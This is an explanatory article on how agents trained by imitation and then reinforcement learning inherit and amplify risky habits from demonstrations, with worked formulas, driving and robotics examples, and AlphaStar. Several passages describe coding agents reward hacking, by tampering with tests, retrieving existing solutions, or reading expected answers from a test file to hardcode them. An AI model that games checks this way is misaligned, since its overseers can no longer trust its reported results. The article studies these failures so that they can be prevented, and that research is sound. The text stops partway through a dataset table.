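# Risky habits in human demonstrations, and how agents trained on them can make the habits worse

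## Copying demonstrations, then improving on them

Imitation learning methods train a machine to act using recorded examples of a task, called demonstrations. These may come from a person, such as a driver whose car logs its cameras and steering, or from the saved outputs of another computer model. Training on them produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Many developers then add an improvement stage, meaning any later training that favours higher-scoring behaviour. This combination works well enough that it is now used in self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. However, demonstrators take risks and cut corners, and a policy can learn those habits along with the skill. The improvement stage can then make the habits more common, more extreme or more general.

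### How copying works

The basic method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. For a dataset $D$ of situations $s$ and actions $a$, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Training lowers the loss by making the demonstrated actions more probable. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for language models, where the situation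 is a prompt and the action is a written response. Training a language model this way is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

No term in the formula measures whether an action was good. Suppose a dataset holds 100 recordings of much the same situation, and the demonstrator acted carefully in 95 of them and carelessly in five. If $q$ is the probability the policy gives to the careful action, the average loss is $-0.95\log q - 0.05\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.95$. The policy with the lowest loss is therefore careless one time in twenty. A policy that gave the careless action zero probability would have an infinite loss.

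Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, according to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Real datasets routinely break that assumption. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions both errors and differing operator styles. During training, developers usually check a policy by measuring its loss on held-out demonstrations. This does little to expose bad habits, because the held-out demonstrations come from the same demonstrators, and a policy that has copied a bad habit scores better than one that hasn't.

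The equal weighting can also make a policy neglect rare behaviours. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) split the loss into one part for each behaviour and showed that each part counts in proportion to its share of the recordings. A rare bad habit therefore has little influence on the policy, which may never learn it properly, but the same is true of a rare good habit. If most of a person's recordings show an arm reaching for a goal and only a few show it steering round an obstacle, the arm may learn the reaching and neglect the steering, even if none of the recordings contain careless actions.

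In driving, the loss is often the distance between the path the policy plans and the path the human took. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distance is a poor measure of danger. When the car ahead brakes hard, a plan that goes a metre past the human's position gets the same loss as one that stays a metre behind it, though only the first risks a rear-end collision. In overtaking, a small sideways error can take the car out of its lane and still add almost nothing to the loss. These examples concern a policy's deviations from the path of a human who drives well. The problem matters more when the human left little room to begin with.

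### How improvement works

A pure copy is at best about as good as its demonstrators, and usually somewhat worse, since its small errors carry it into situations the recordings never covered. Reinforcement learning is the standard way past this. The agent makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. In robotics this is the first stage at which success enters the objective at all, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey that compares robot training with the brain. Jiang and colleagues write the common form as

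$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price. The reference is usually the imitation-trained policy, so the penalty holds on to whatever that policy copied, good and bad. A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent try the same task several times and favours the attempts that beat the group's average. A group whose attempts all score the same teaches it nothing.

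The other common form, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is simpler. The agent makes many attempts, a checker throws out the failures, and the developer runs SFT on the rest, so the agent's own attempts serve as the demonstrations. Developers can do this once or repeat it, sampling each round from the latest policy.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two forms on a small language model, using the same counting problems and the same automatic checker. On problems the model could sometimes solve already, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on test questions, while retraining on successes reached 66.9% after one round and 70.1% after three. GRPO made the model more reliable. It raised the chance that a single sampled attempt succeeded from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the training problems, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 tries stayed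 at 96 to 98%. The training made the model do regularly what it already did occasionally, which is useful in arithmetic but would be less welcome if the occasional behavior were cheating.

Whether training rewards cheating depends on how the agent is scored. The score used in training is the proxy reward, and the true reward measures what the designers wanted. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without the true one. For a coding agent, the proxy is typically a set of automatic tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) stresses that such tests check the final program, not how the agent arrived at it. The team, which builds Alibaba's language models, reviewed one model's runs on software tasks and found that it tampered with the tests in 3.7% of them and retrieved an existing solution in 4.3%. The retrieval runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs.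 The tampering runs passed only 47% of the time, but the team had already hardened the environment against some leaks, and these runs may have been on harder tasks. These figures suggest that reinforcement learning would encourage retrieval more than tampering.

### The same two steps in a car, a robot arm and a language model

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model is trained on 80,000 hours of recorded driving, and the SFT step uses 700,000 video segments, each with a written explanation of the driver's decision. Human drivers supplied the paths, but people wrote or verified only roughly a tenth of the explanations, and models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. Reinforcement learning follows, using GRPO with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Part of the reward grades the explanation and its agreement with the planned motion.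 Another part grades the motion itself by its distance from the recorded path, whether a collision occurs, and how jerky the ride is. The collision term records only whether the car hits something, so passing a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare scores the same on it as passing with two metres. The distance term favours whichever gap the recorded driver chose.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a system for training robot arms. The policy first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on human demonstrations of one job, such as folding laundry or making espresso. Next the robot practises the job, while a human operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when things go wrong. People label each attempt a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step and many more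 for failing, so the reward favours succeeding quickly. A second network uses these scores to estimate whether each action did better than expected, and the policy learns to produce the actions that did. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour.

The labels count some accidents as failures, such as dropping the espresso machine's filter holder or spilling the coffee, but rough handling that no label covers is not penalised and may save time. The method also marks every human correction as a good action. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, which carries the textbook assumption of behaviour cloning into the improvement stage.

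Language models can also be trained by imitation first and reinforcement learning second, and in two recent papers the demonstrations came from models rather than people. For *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the developers ran an existing model ten times on each of a set of programming tasks, kept the 6,548 runs whose code passed the tests, and retrained the model on those. This raised its score on a standard benchmark of software bugs from about 11% to about 20%, before any reinforcement learning. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for a smaller model to imitate. The smaller model was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for anything else.

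### Two kinds of risky demonstration

A driver overtakes a cyclist with a gap of 1.55 metres on a road where the law requires 1.5. This is a near-boundary demonstration, meaning one that stays within the safety limit with little room to spare. The safety margin is the distance between what the agent does and the limit it must not cross, here five centimetres. Suppose a policy trained to copy this driver reproduces the gap correctly on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten centimetres. About 31% of its passes will then be closer than the law allows, although none of the demonstrations were. If the driver had left 1.9 metres, the same errors would make about three passes in 100,000 too close.

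The second kind is the shortcut, a way of finishing or appearing to finish a task that skips a safety or honesty requirement. To meet a deadline, for example, a programmer might disable a failing test, which changes the project's status to passing. The demonstration itself breaks the requirement, so even an accurate copy can do harm.

People have ordinary reasons for taking risky shortcuts. One is that the shortcuts rarely cause harm. If one close pass of a cyclist in 100,000 ended in a collision, a driver who made one every day for thirty years would have about a 90% chance of never hitting anybody, and would probably conclude that the habit was safe. Shortcuts also save time immediately, while any harm comes later and often affects somebody else. The demonstrator may not even notice the harm. The driver doesn't feel the rush of air that the cyclist feels, and a programmer who gets around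 a failing test may believe the test was broken. When models produce the demonstrations, shortcuts can enter the training data without any of these motives. If tests are the only filter on the models' output, runs that passed improperly are included along with the legitimate ones.

Screening removes some risky demonstrations. The human annotators for *Alpamayo-R1* had instructions to discard clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. But they could easily keep a clip of a legal pass with five centimetres to spare, because on its own the clip looks like normal driving.

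### Telling inheritance from amplification

An agent that disables tests might have copied the habit at its original rate, or training might have made it worse. Inheritance means that the agent shows the risky behaviour about as often as its demonstrations did. Amplification means that it shows the behaviour more often, more strongly or in more settings. The three forms can occur separately:

- Frequency: the programmer disabled one failing test in fifty, and the agent disables one in three.
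- Severity: the driver left 1.55 metres, and the car leaves 1.2.
- Breadth: the demonstrations skipped only software tests, and the agent also starts to invent results in written reports.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs in the demonstrations, in the agent after imitation, and in the agent after improvement. The first rate is the contamination ratio, if it is measured as the share of demonstrations that contain the behaviour. The invented figures below show how the readings differ.

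| In the data | After imitation | After improvement | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | Inheritance |
| 2% | 2% | 30% | Inheritance, then amplification in the improvement stage |
| 2% | 12% | 12% | Amplification during imitation; improvement added nothing |
| 0% | 0% | 30% | The agent found the behaviour during improvement |

Severity needs a measured quantity, such as the gap in metres, at the same three points. Breadth needs tests in settings that the demonstrations never covered. (Why the second row can happen at all is a matter of some simple formulas, which come next.)

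Even three accurate rates can be misread. An agent might have reached 30% without any bad examples by finding the shortcut itself, so attributing the behaviour to the demonstrations requires a second agent, trained the same way on data with the risky examples removed. The rates must also be measured the same way each time. When Chaudhry retrained the model once on its own successes, accuracy hardly changed if the model always gave its most probable answer, but rose by 9 to 12 points if it sampled its answers at random. A rate of risky behaviour could shift in the same way. Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a reward that depended only on the answer's form, not its correctness, and sampled accuracy still rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, so a change after reinforcement learning may not come from the part of the reward one suspects.

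By this standard, the Qwen Team's tampering figures support neither claim. They give one model's rate, 3.7%, at one point in its training. Without earlier rates, we can't tell whether the model copied the habit, training made it more frequent, or the model discovered it on its own.

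## Why improvement can turn a rare habit into a common one

A language model that cheats on 1% of its programming tasks after imitation learning may cheat on most of them after reinforcement learning. This can happen without any more bad examples, and with a reward function that has no term for cheating, as long as cheating scores better on average than the model's other attempts. How far the habit spreads depends on how common it was at the start, how much better it scores, and how strongly the training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

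### Reweighting under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective given earlier has an exact solution. For any one prompt $x$, with reference policy $\pi_0$ and penalty price $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

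$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so every other policy does worse. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

Now take two kinds of response with fixed rewards, a shortcut $S$ and honest work $H$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$:

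$$\frac{\pi^*(S)}{\pi^*(H)} = \frac{\pi_0(S)}{\pi_0(H)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_S - r_H}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the shortcut makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses and always earns a reward of 1.0, while honest work always earns 0.3, perhaps because it passes three tests in ten. The starting odds of the shortcut are 1 to 99, and the reward gap is 0.7, so the best policy multiplies those odds by $e^{0.7/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 1,097, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1, and the best policy takes the shortcut 92% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only about 4, and the shortcut's share rises to 4%.

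| Penalty strength β | Odds of the shortcut multiplied by | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 33 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 1.2 million | over 99.9% |

Only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. With no penalty, the best policy takes the shortcut every time, however small its advantage.

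Deleting bad demonstrations helps less than one might expect. If the developers removed half of them, so that the shortcut started at 0.5% instead of 1%, its final share at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be 85%. Starting at 0.1%, it would be 52%. Fixing the reward has a larger effect because the starting share is only a multiplier in the formula, while the reward gap is in an exponent. If a checker caught the shortcut and gave it zero, against 0.3 for honest work, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.05%.

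The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to the optimum, but not how it gets there. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update to the log-odds of a habit with share $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. A rare habit also appears in few of the comparisons that training relies on. With GRPO, a 1% habit appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Growth therefore tends to start slowly and then speed up, so a developer who checks early may see nothing alarming.

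In the worked example, honest work always earned the same reward. Suppose instead that every response either passes or fails, with rewards of 1 and 0, and honest work passes 30% of the time. The average rewards are still 1.0 for the shortcut and 0.3 for honest work, but the formula raises the probability of each passing honest response by the same factor as the shortcut's. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shortcut's share reaches only 3.3%, and nearly all the rest goes to correct honest work. Under that ideal policy, however, honest work almost always produces a correct answer, which a real network may be unable to achieve because the tasks are too hard for it. In that case honest work still averages 0.3, and the shortcut's share moves towards 92%. On this reasoning, shortcuts spread most where the agent can't learn to do the job properly.

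### Retraining on successes

When developers discard an agent's failed attempts and retrain it on the rest, each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by $p_S/p_H$, where $p_S$ is the pass rate for shortcuts and $p_H$ is the pass rate for honest attempts. This assumes that the retrained agent reproduces the mix in its new training data and that neither pass rate changes.

If a shortcut always passes and honest work passes 30% of the time, the shortcut's odds multiply by 3.3 each round. Its share grows from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and then about 55% after four rounds, and reaches 93% after six. If honest work passes 95% of the time, the multiplier is only 1.05. The shortcut's share is then still under 1.2% after three rounds, and takes about 90 rounds to reach half.

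This makes hard tasks more dangerous than easy ones. But developers have good reason to choose hard tasks, since an agent learns little from tasks it already passes.

The outcome also depends on how fast honest work improves. If its pass rate over four rounds is 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the shortcut ends at about 10% instead of 55%, and its growth has almost stopped. If the agent finds the shortcut before it learns the honest method, the shortcut may come to dominate, and the agent then gets little practice at honest work.

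Filtering makes a shortcut more common only if runs that use it pass more often than average. One round multiplies a behaviour's share by its own pass rate divided by the average pass rate. With the Qwen Team's figures for its coding model, one round would raise the retrieval of existing solutions from 4.3% to about 5.2% and lower test tampering from 3.7% to about 2.9%, because the tampering runs passed less often than average.

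### How a safety margin shrinks

When demonstrations come close to a safety limit, the distance to that limit is what changes, and the damage can begin before the agent receives any reward. Suppose a car must leave cyclists at least 1.0 metre. The human driver leaves 1.3 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the clearances follow a normal distribution, the limit is three standard deviations below the mean, and the driver breaks it on 0.13% of passes.

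A clone of this driver reproduces the average but adds its own errors to the variation it copied, which raises the standard deviation to 0.2 metres. The limit is now 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so the clone breaks it on 6.7% of passes, about fifty times as often as the human. An improvement stage then rewards speed, and passing closer saves a little time. If this reduces the average clearance to 1.1 metres, the violation rate rises to 31%.

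| Stage | Mean clearance | Spread | Passes under 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.13% |
| After imitation | 1.3 m | 0.2 m | 6.7% |
| After a reward for speed | 1.1 m | 0.2 m | 31% |

Both stages amplify the risk here, in different ways. Imitation widened the spread, and improvement moved the average.

The reweighting formula shows how these two effects interact. Let the reward fall by $k$ for every extra metre of clearance, and let the reference policy's clearances be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that distribution by $\exp(-km/\beta)$, where $m$ is the clearance, gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of

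$$\mu - \frac{k\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the clone's average drops by 0.2 metres, as in the example. If the clone had matched the human's spread of 0.1, the same reward and penalty would have moved its average by only 0.05 metres, and it would have broken the limit on 0.6% of passes. An imprecise clone breaks the limit more often to begin with, and the reward then lowers its average further because it already makes many close passes.

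This calculation assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the one-metre limit. If the reward subtracted 0.5 points for every pass under one metre, the same formula would give a violation rate of about 0.3% instead of 31%. Penalising only collisions reduces violations much less, because most close passes don't end in a collision.

Practice might also make the car more precise, but that wouldn't restore the safety margin lost in training for a higher reward. Even if the car's spread came back down to the human's 0.1 metres, an average of 1.1 metres would leave 16% of passes too close.

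### Errors that compound

The clone in this example is equally imprecise on every pass. In a long task, a small error can also make further errors more likely, because it takes the agent into a situation slightly unlike the recorded ones.

Ross and Bagnell put a bound on this effect in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, and the clone picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Over a task of $H$ steps, up to a constant factor, the clone's extra expected cost is at most

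$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

The square comes from the inability to recover. A mistake can happen at any of the $H$ steps, and in the worst case it spoils all the steps that remain. For example, in a task of 100 steps, a clone that errs at one step in a thousand would spend an average of 0.1 steps off course if it could recover immediately, but about 4.9 if it never recovered. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the squared dependence can't be improved for behaviour cloning in general, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). In many real tasks, recovery is easier than in this worst case. A car that drifts slightly within its lane, for instance, can usually steer back.

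Compounding error is a separate problem from copying bad habits, because it can arise even from perfect demonstrations. It is more dangerous when the demonstrations are close to the safety limit, since the agent then has less room to drift before doing harm. Skilled demonstrators can also leave out examples of recovering from mistakes. A driver who never gets within 90 centimetres of a cyclist never records how to move back out from there. Reinforcement learning can help here because the agent practises in the situations its own errors produce.

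### Tests on language models

The formulas predict that a behaviour will grow if it scores well, even if it starts out rare. Three experiments tested something close to this on small language models, with harmless differences in style or method in place of shortcuts. (Countdown-Code, a coding experiment in which 1.2% of the examples cheated, tests the harmful case.)

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The data included three sets of worked mathematics problems, all written by other models. In TinyGSM, GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions as Python functions. OpenMathInstruct1 used a different code format, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. Each format has recognisable features, so the researchers could count how often a model used it. They then trained the models with Proximal Policy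 Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The models quickly settled on one format. In one run, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within the first pass through the training problems, it had switched mostly to TinyGSM, the less common format, because those answers were more accurate and scored better.

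Less accurate formats almost vanished, which is a stronger effect than the ideal solution implies. With rewards of 1 and 0, reweighting should favour correct answers in every format, so a less accurate format should shrink only in proportion to its accuracy. A likely reason for the stronger effect is that a model commits to a format in its first few words, well before it reaches an answer. Training on those words makes the whole format more or less common according to its average score. A coding agent that decides early to look for a way round the tests might be affected in the same way.

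Training didn't always favour the most accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data, the model started with a similar mix of formats and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet training shifted the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy fell. Larger models, with a billion parameters, usually shifted towards prose, even in one case where prose was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. A format's initial share and accuracy are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether it will spread.

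Zhao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. Under PPO, raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose answers with about the same final accuracy, as expected from the formula. Under GRPO, the same increase didn't stop the takeover. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their version of PPO subtracted the penalty from the reward, while GRPO put it in the loss. Removing the penalty gave results much like those at 0.001. A developer therefore can't assume that using a KL penalty will prevent a takeover.

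Retraining on successes produced only a mild shift towards one format over three rounds. This is slower than you would expect from compounding selection if one format were much more accurate. But the researchers restarted from the original model each round, using the latest model only to generate new examples, and they think this limited the shift. Restarting also limited learning, and one model that reached 60% accuracy with PPO stayed below 45% after three rounds of retraining.

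### Learning when to use a method

In *Echo Chamber*, one format usually took over everywhere. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found more discriminating selection. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

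The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or an even mixture. All three copies scored about 80% on short problems. The mixed copy had learned both methods but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then separated the three:

| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on long problems before RL | After RL |
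|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed copy learned to match the method to the problem, mostly over about 40 training steps. The backward-only copy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suited it but made no progress on the others. None of the copies developed the method missing from its data.

When 90% of the training problems favoured forward working, the mixed copy came to use it about 90% of the time. So how often a model uses a method depends partly on how many of its problems suit that method. The measured rate of a risky habit can therefore depend on which tasks are tested. Suppose that on 10% of a coding agent's tasks, honest work usually fails and a shortcut passes. The agent could learn to cheat on nearly all of those tasks and hardly ever on the rest. Its overall cheating rate would be about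 10%, but a test made up of easy tasks would find almost no cheating.

### Copied habits that fade, and habits that ride along

The same process can remove habits that an agent copied. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, a Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and a Llama model reached 30%. The Qwen model already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while the Llama model rarely did either.

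To test whether those habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned the Llama model on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model matched the Qwen model's performance. It checked results and backtracked more than before, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less.

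A weakened habit didn't fade during training when it was the only one the examples paired with backtracking. This fits the reward, which scores the final answer. Any habit that regularly accompanies correct answers can therefore survive, whether or not it contributes to them. A harmful habit could persist in the same way, for example if the demonstrators who wrote the best code also tended to leave known faults undocumented.

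Gandhi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples that showed the four habits but always reached the wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, it performed as well as the model that had learned from correct examples. For this puzzle, the habits in the demonstrations mattered more than whether the answers were right. Filtering demonstrations only by their final answers may therefore have little effect on which habits the agent later develops.

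Habits can also change form. Early in training, the Qwen model wrote out checks of its arithmetic, such as noting that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until one worked. Someone counting only the written checks would have seen the habit disappear, although the model was still testing its answers.

### Can improvement create behaviour from nothing?

Reweighting can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. In practice, language models give almost every response some tiny probability, so what matters is whether a behaviour occurs often enough to show up during training.

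In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach three small models to combine two operations they had only learned separately. Both operations acted on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. After teaching the models each operation, Qu used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train them on problems that needed a sequence of both. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries per problem. Two of the three still scored zero afterwards.

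The third model, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 48%. According to its training logs, though, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began, and those rare successes were apparently enough. In another condition, the models had practised only one operation on its own but had also seen 300 worked combinations, and their success rates grew from 0.1–0.5% to 17–40%. These solutions were correct, but the training reinforced them only because they scored well.

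Not finding a shortcut in a sample is thus weak evidence that the model never takes it. A habit that occurs in 0.03% of responses has about a 6% chance of not appearing in 9,600 independent samples, the number Qu took for each model. Such a habit could still grow to about 25% of responses under the reweighting formula, with the reward gap of 0.7 and $\beta = 0.1$ used above.

There is also stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. Qu describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions but held back their combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. In an arithmetic task, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to problems with three to five parts when the fine-tuning data contained two-part problems.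 But without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Qu attributes the difference to whether complete successes ever occur during training, which would account for both teams' results.

If models can learn to combine skills in new ways, cleaning the demonstrations can't rule out new shortcuts. A coding agent legitimately needs to know how to read files and how to write a function that returns a fixed value. Together, these skills let it read the expected answers from the test file and write a function that returns them, even if no demonstration showed it how.

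### When copying removes errors

Imitation sometimes makes an agent safer than its demonstrator. Researchers who trained agents to imitate human operators in the early 1990s noticed that these clones could perform more smoothly than the operators, and called this the clean-up effect. When training minimises the squared distance between the clone's action and the human's, the best prediction in any situation is the average of the human's actions there. If a driver's clearance varies randomly around 1.3 metres, the clone aims for 1.3 metres every time.

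A policy that chooses between separate actions and has copied carelessness one time in twenty will be careless that often only if it samples actions according to their learned probabilities. If it always takes the most probable action, it will never be careless in that situation. But this rule also makes a majority habit universal, so if programmers skip a slow test 60% of the time, the policy will skip it every time.

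Averaging reduces errors that differ from one occasion to the next, but it preserves habits that most demonstrators share. If everybody in a dataset passes cyclists too closely, the average will also be too close. Averaging can also create dangers. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average path goes straight into it.

Averaging out the human's random variation also may not make up for the clone's own errors. In the clearance example, those errors have a standard deviation of about 0.17 metres and would remain even if all of the human's variation were removed. The clone's violation rate would fall from 6.7% to 4.2%, still about thirty times the human's. Whether a clone is safer than its demonstrator depends on how much of the demonstrator's risk came from random slips and how precise the clone is.

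### AlphaStar and spam clicking

People were arguing about the growth of copied habits well before the experiments on language models. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaStar, a program that had beaten the professional players TLO and MaNa at the strategy game StarCraft II. It had first imitated recorded human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, though TLO's rapid-fire keys inflated his figure. DeepMind attributed the program's low average partly to its imitation of humans, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

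Aleksi Pietikäinen disputed this in a blog post that Boing Boing reported. StarCraft players often "spam click", making rapid, useless clicks in quiet moments. Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had copied this habit and couldn't unlearn it, and that DeepMind had therefore loosened the program's speed limit. With the looser limit, reinforcement learning could then produce bursts of superhuman control in battle. In this account, the useless clicking itself didn't become more common.

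Two statements by Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, support part of the argument. He said at the time that the program often repeated commands needlessly because it had learned from humans. He also said that DeepMind had based the speed limits on human statistics, allowing up to 600 actions a minute over five seconds. Since human click counts include needless clicks, a limit based on them allows many more useful actions than a person could manage. This would give the program an advantage even if nobody had loosened the limit to accommodate its clicking.

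Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games. In the second game between AlphaStar and the human player MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early on by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in battle. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy and no spam clicking. The bursts that helped AlphaStar win therefore differed from the behaviour it had copied.

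Later results suggest that AlphaStar didn't need superhuman speed to play well. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a version whose peak speeds were well below those of humans but which ranked above 99.8% of human players. In tests, the program became weaker when its speed limit was either tightened or loosened. Loosening the limit may have hurt because the program then concentrated on controlling individual units instead of learning varied strategies. DeepMind also penalized this version throughout reinforcement learning for departing from the policy it had learned from humans, which would tend to preserve useless clicks along with useful tactics. To test Pietikäinen's explanation, DeepMind would have had to train another AlphaStar on recordings with the spam clicks removed and see whether it could play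 as well under a stricter limit.

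## Public driving datasets and the planners trained on them

Much research on self-driving cars relies on public recordings of real traffic. Sensors on cars or drones record everyone on a stretch of road, and software works out where each car, cyclist and pedestrian was, often ten times a second. A planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next, can learn by behaviour cloning to follow the paths that human drivers took. The more often people in the recordings break rules or come close to crashing, the more bad habits the planner could pick up.

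### Counting close calls

In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) looked for violations of traffic and safety rules in four datasets. Sensor-equipped cars recorded three of them, Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, which each hold 763 to 1,500 hours of driving. The fourth, DeepUrban, is 66 hours of drone footage. The researchers cut the recordings into 11-second scenes and flagged every road user who crossed any of several thresholds.

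One threshold concerns time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if both carry on as they are. The researchers took the path that each one went on to follow and moved both along it, starting from their current speed $v$ and acceleration $a$. After $t$ seconds, each has travelled

$$\Delta x = v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

Kurenkov and colleagues tried $t$ = 0.5 seconds, then 1.0, and so on up to 40. The time to collision is the first $t$ at which the two vehicles would overlap. For example, a car doing 10 metres per second, 14 metres behind a parked van, would hit it after 1.4 seconds, which is recorded as 1.5 because $t$ increases in half-second steps. If the driver is already braking at 4 m/s², the car stops after 12.5 metres and doesn't hit the van. Earlier researchers had suggested critical values between 1.5 and 4 seconds. Kurenkov and colleagues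 chose 2, to catch only the most serious cases.

They also flagged speeds above 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the usual limit in German towns and close to the 30 mph limit in many American ones. For cyclists, they flagged sideways distances under 1.5 metres, the legal minimum when overtaking a cyclist in German towns.

| Dataset | Road users | Speed over 14 m/s | Acceleration or braking over 6 m/s² | Time to collision under 2 s | Under 1.5 m from a cyclist |
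|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (training) | 8.1 million | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.01% |
| Lyft (training) | 40.9 million | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
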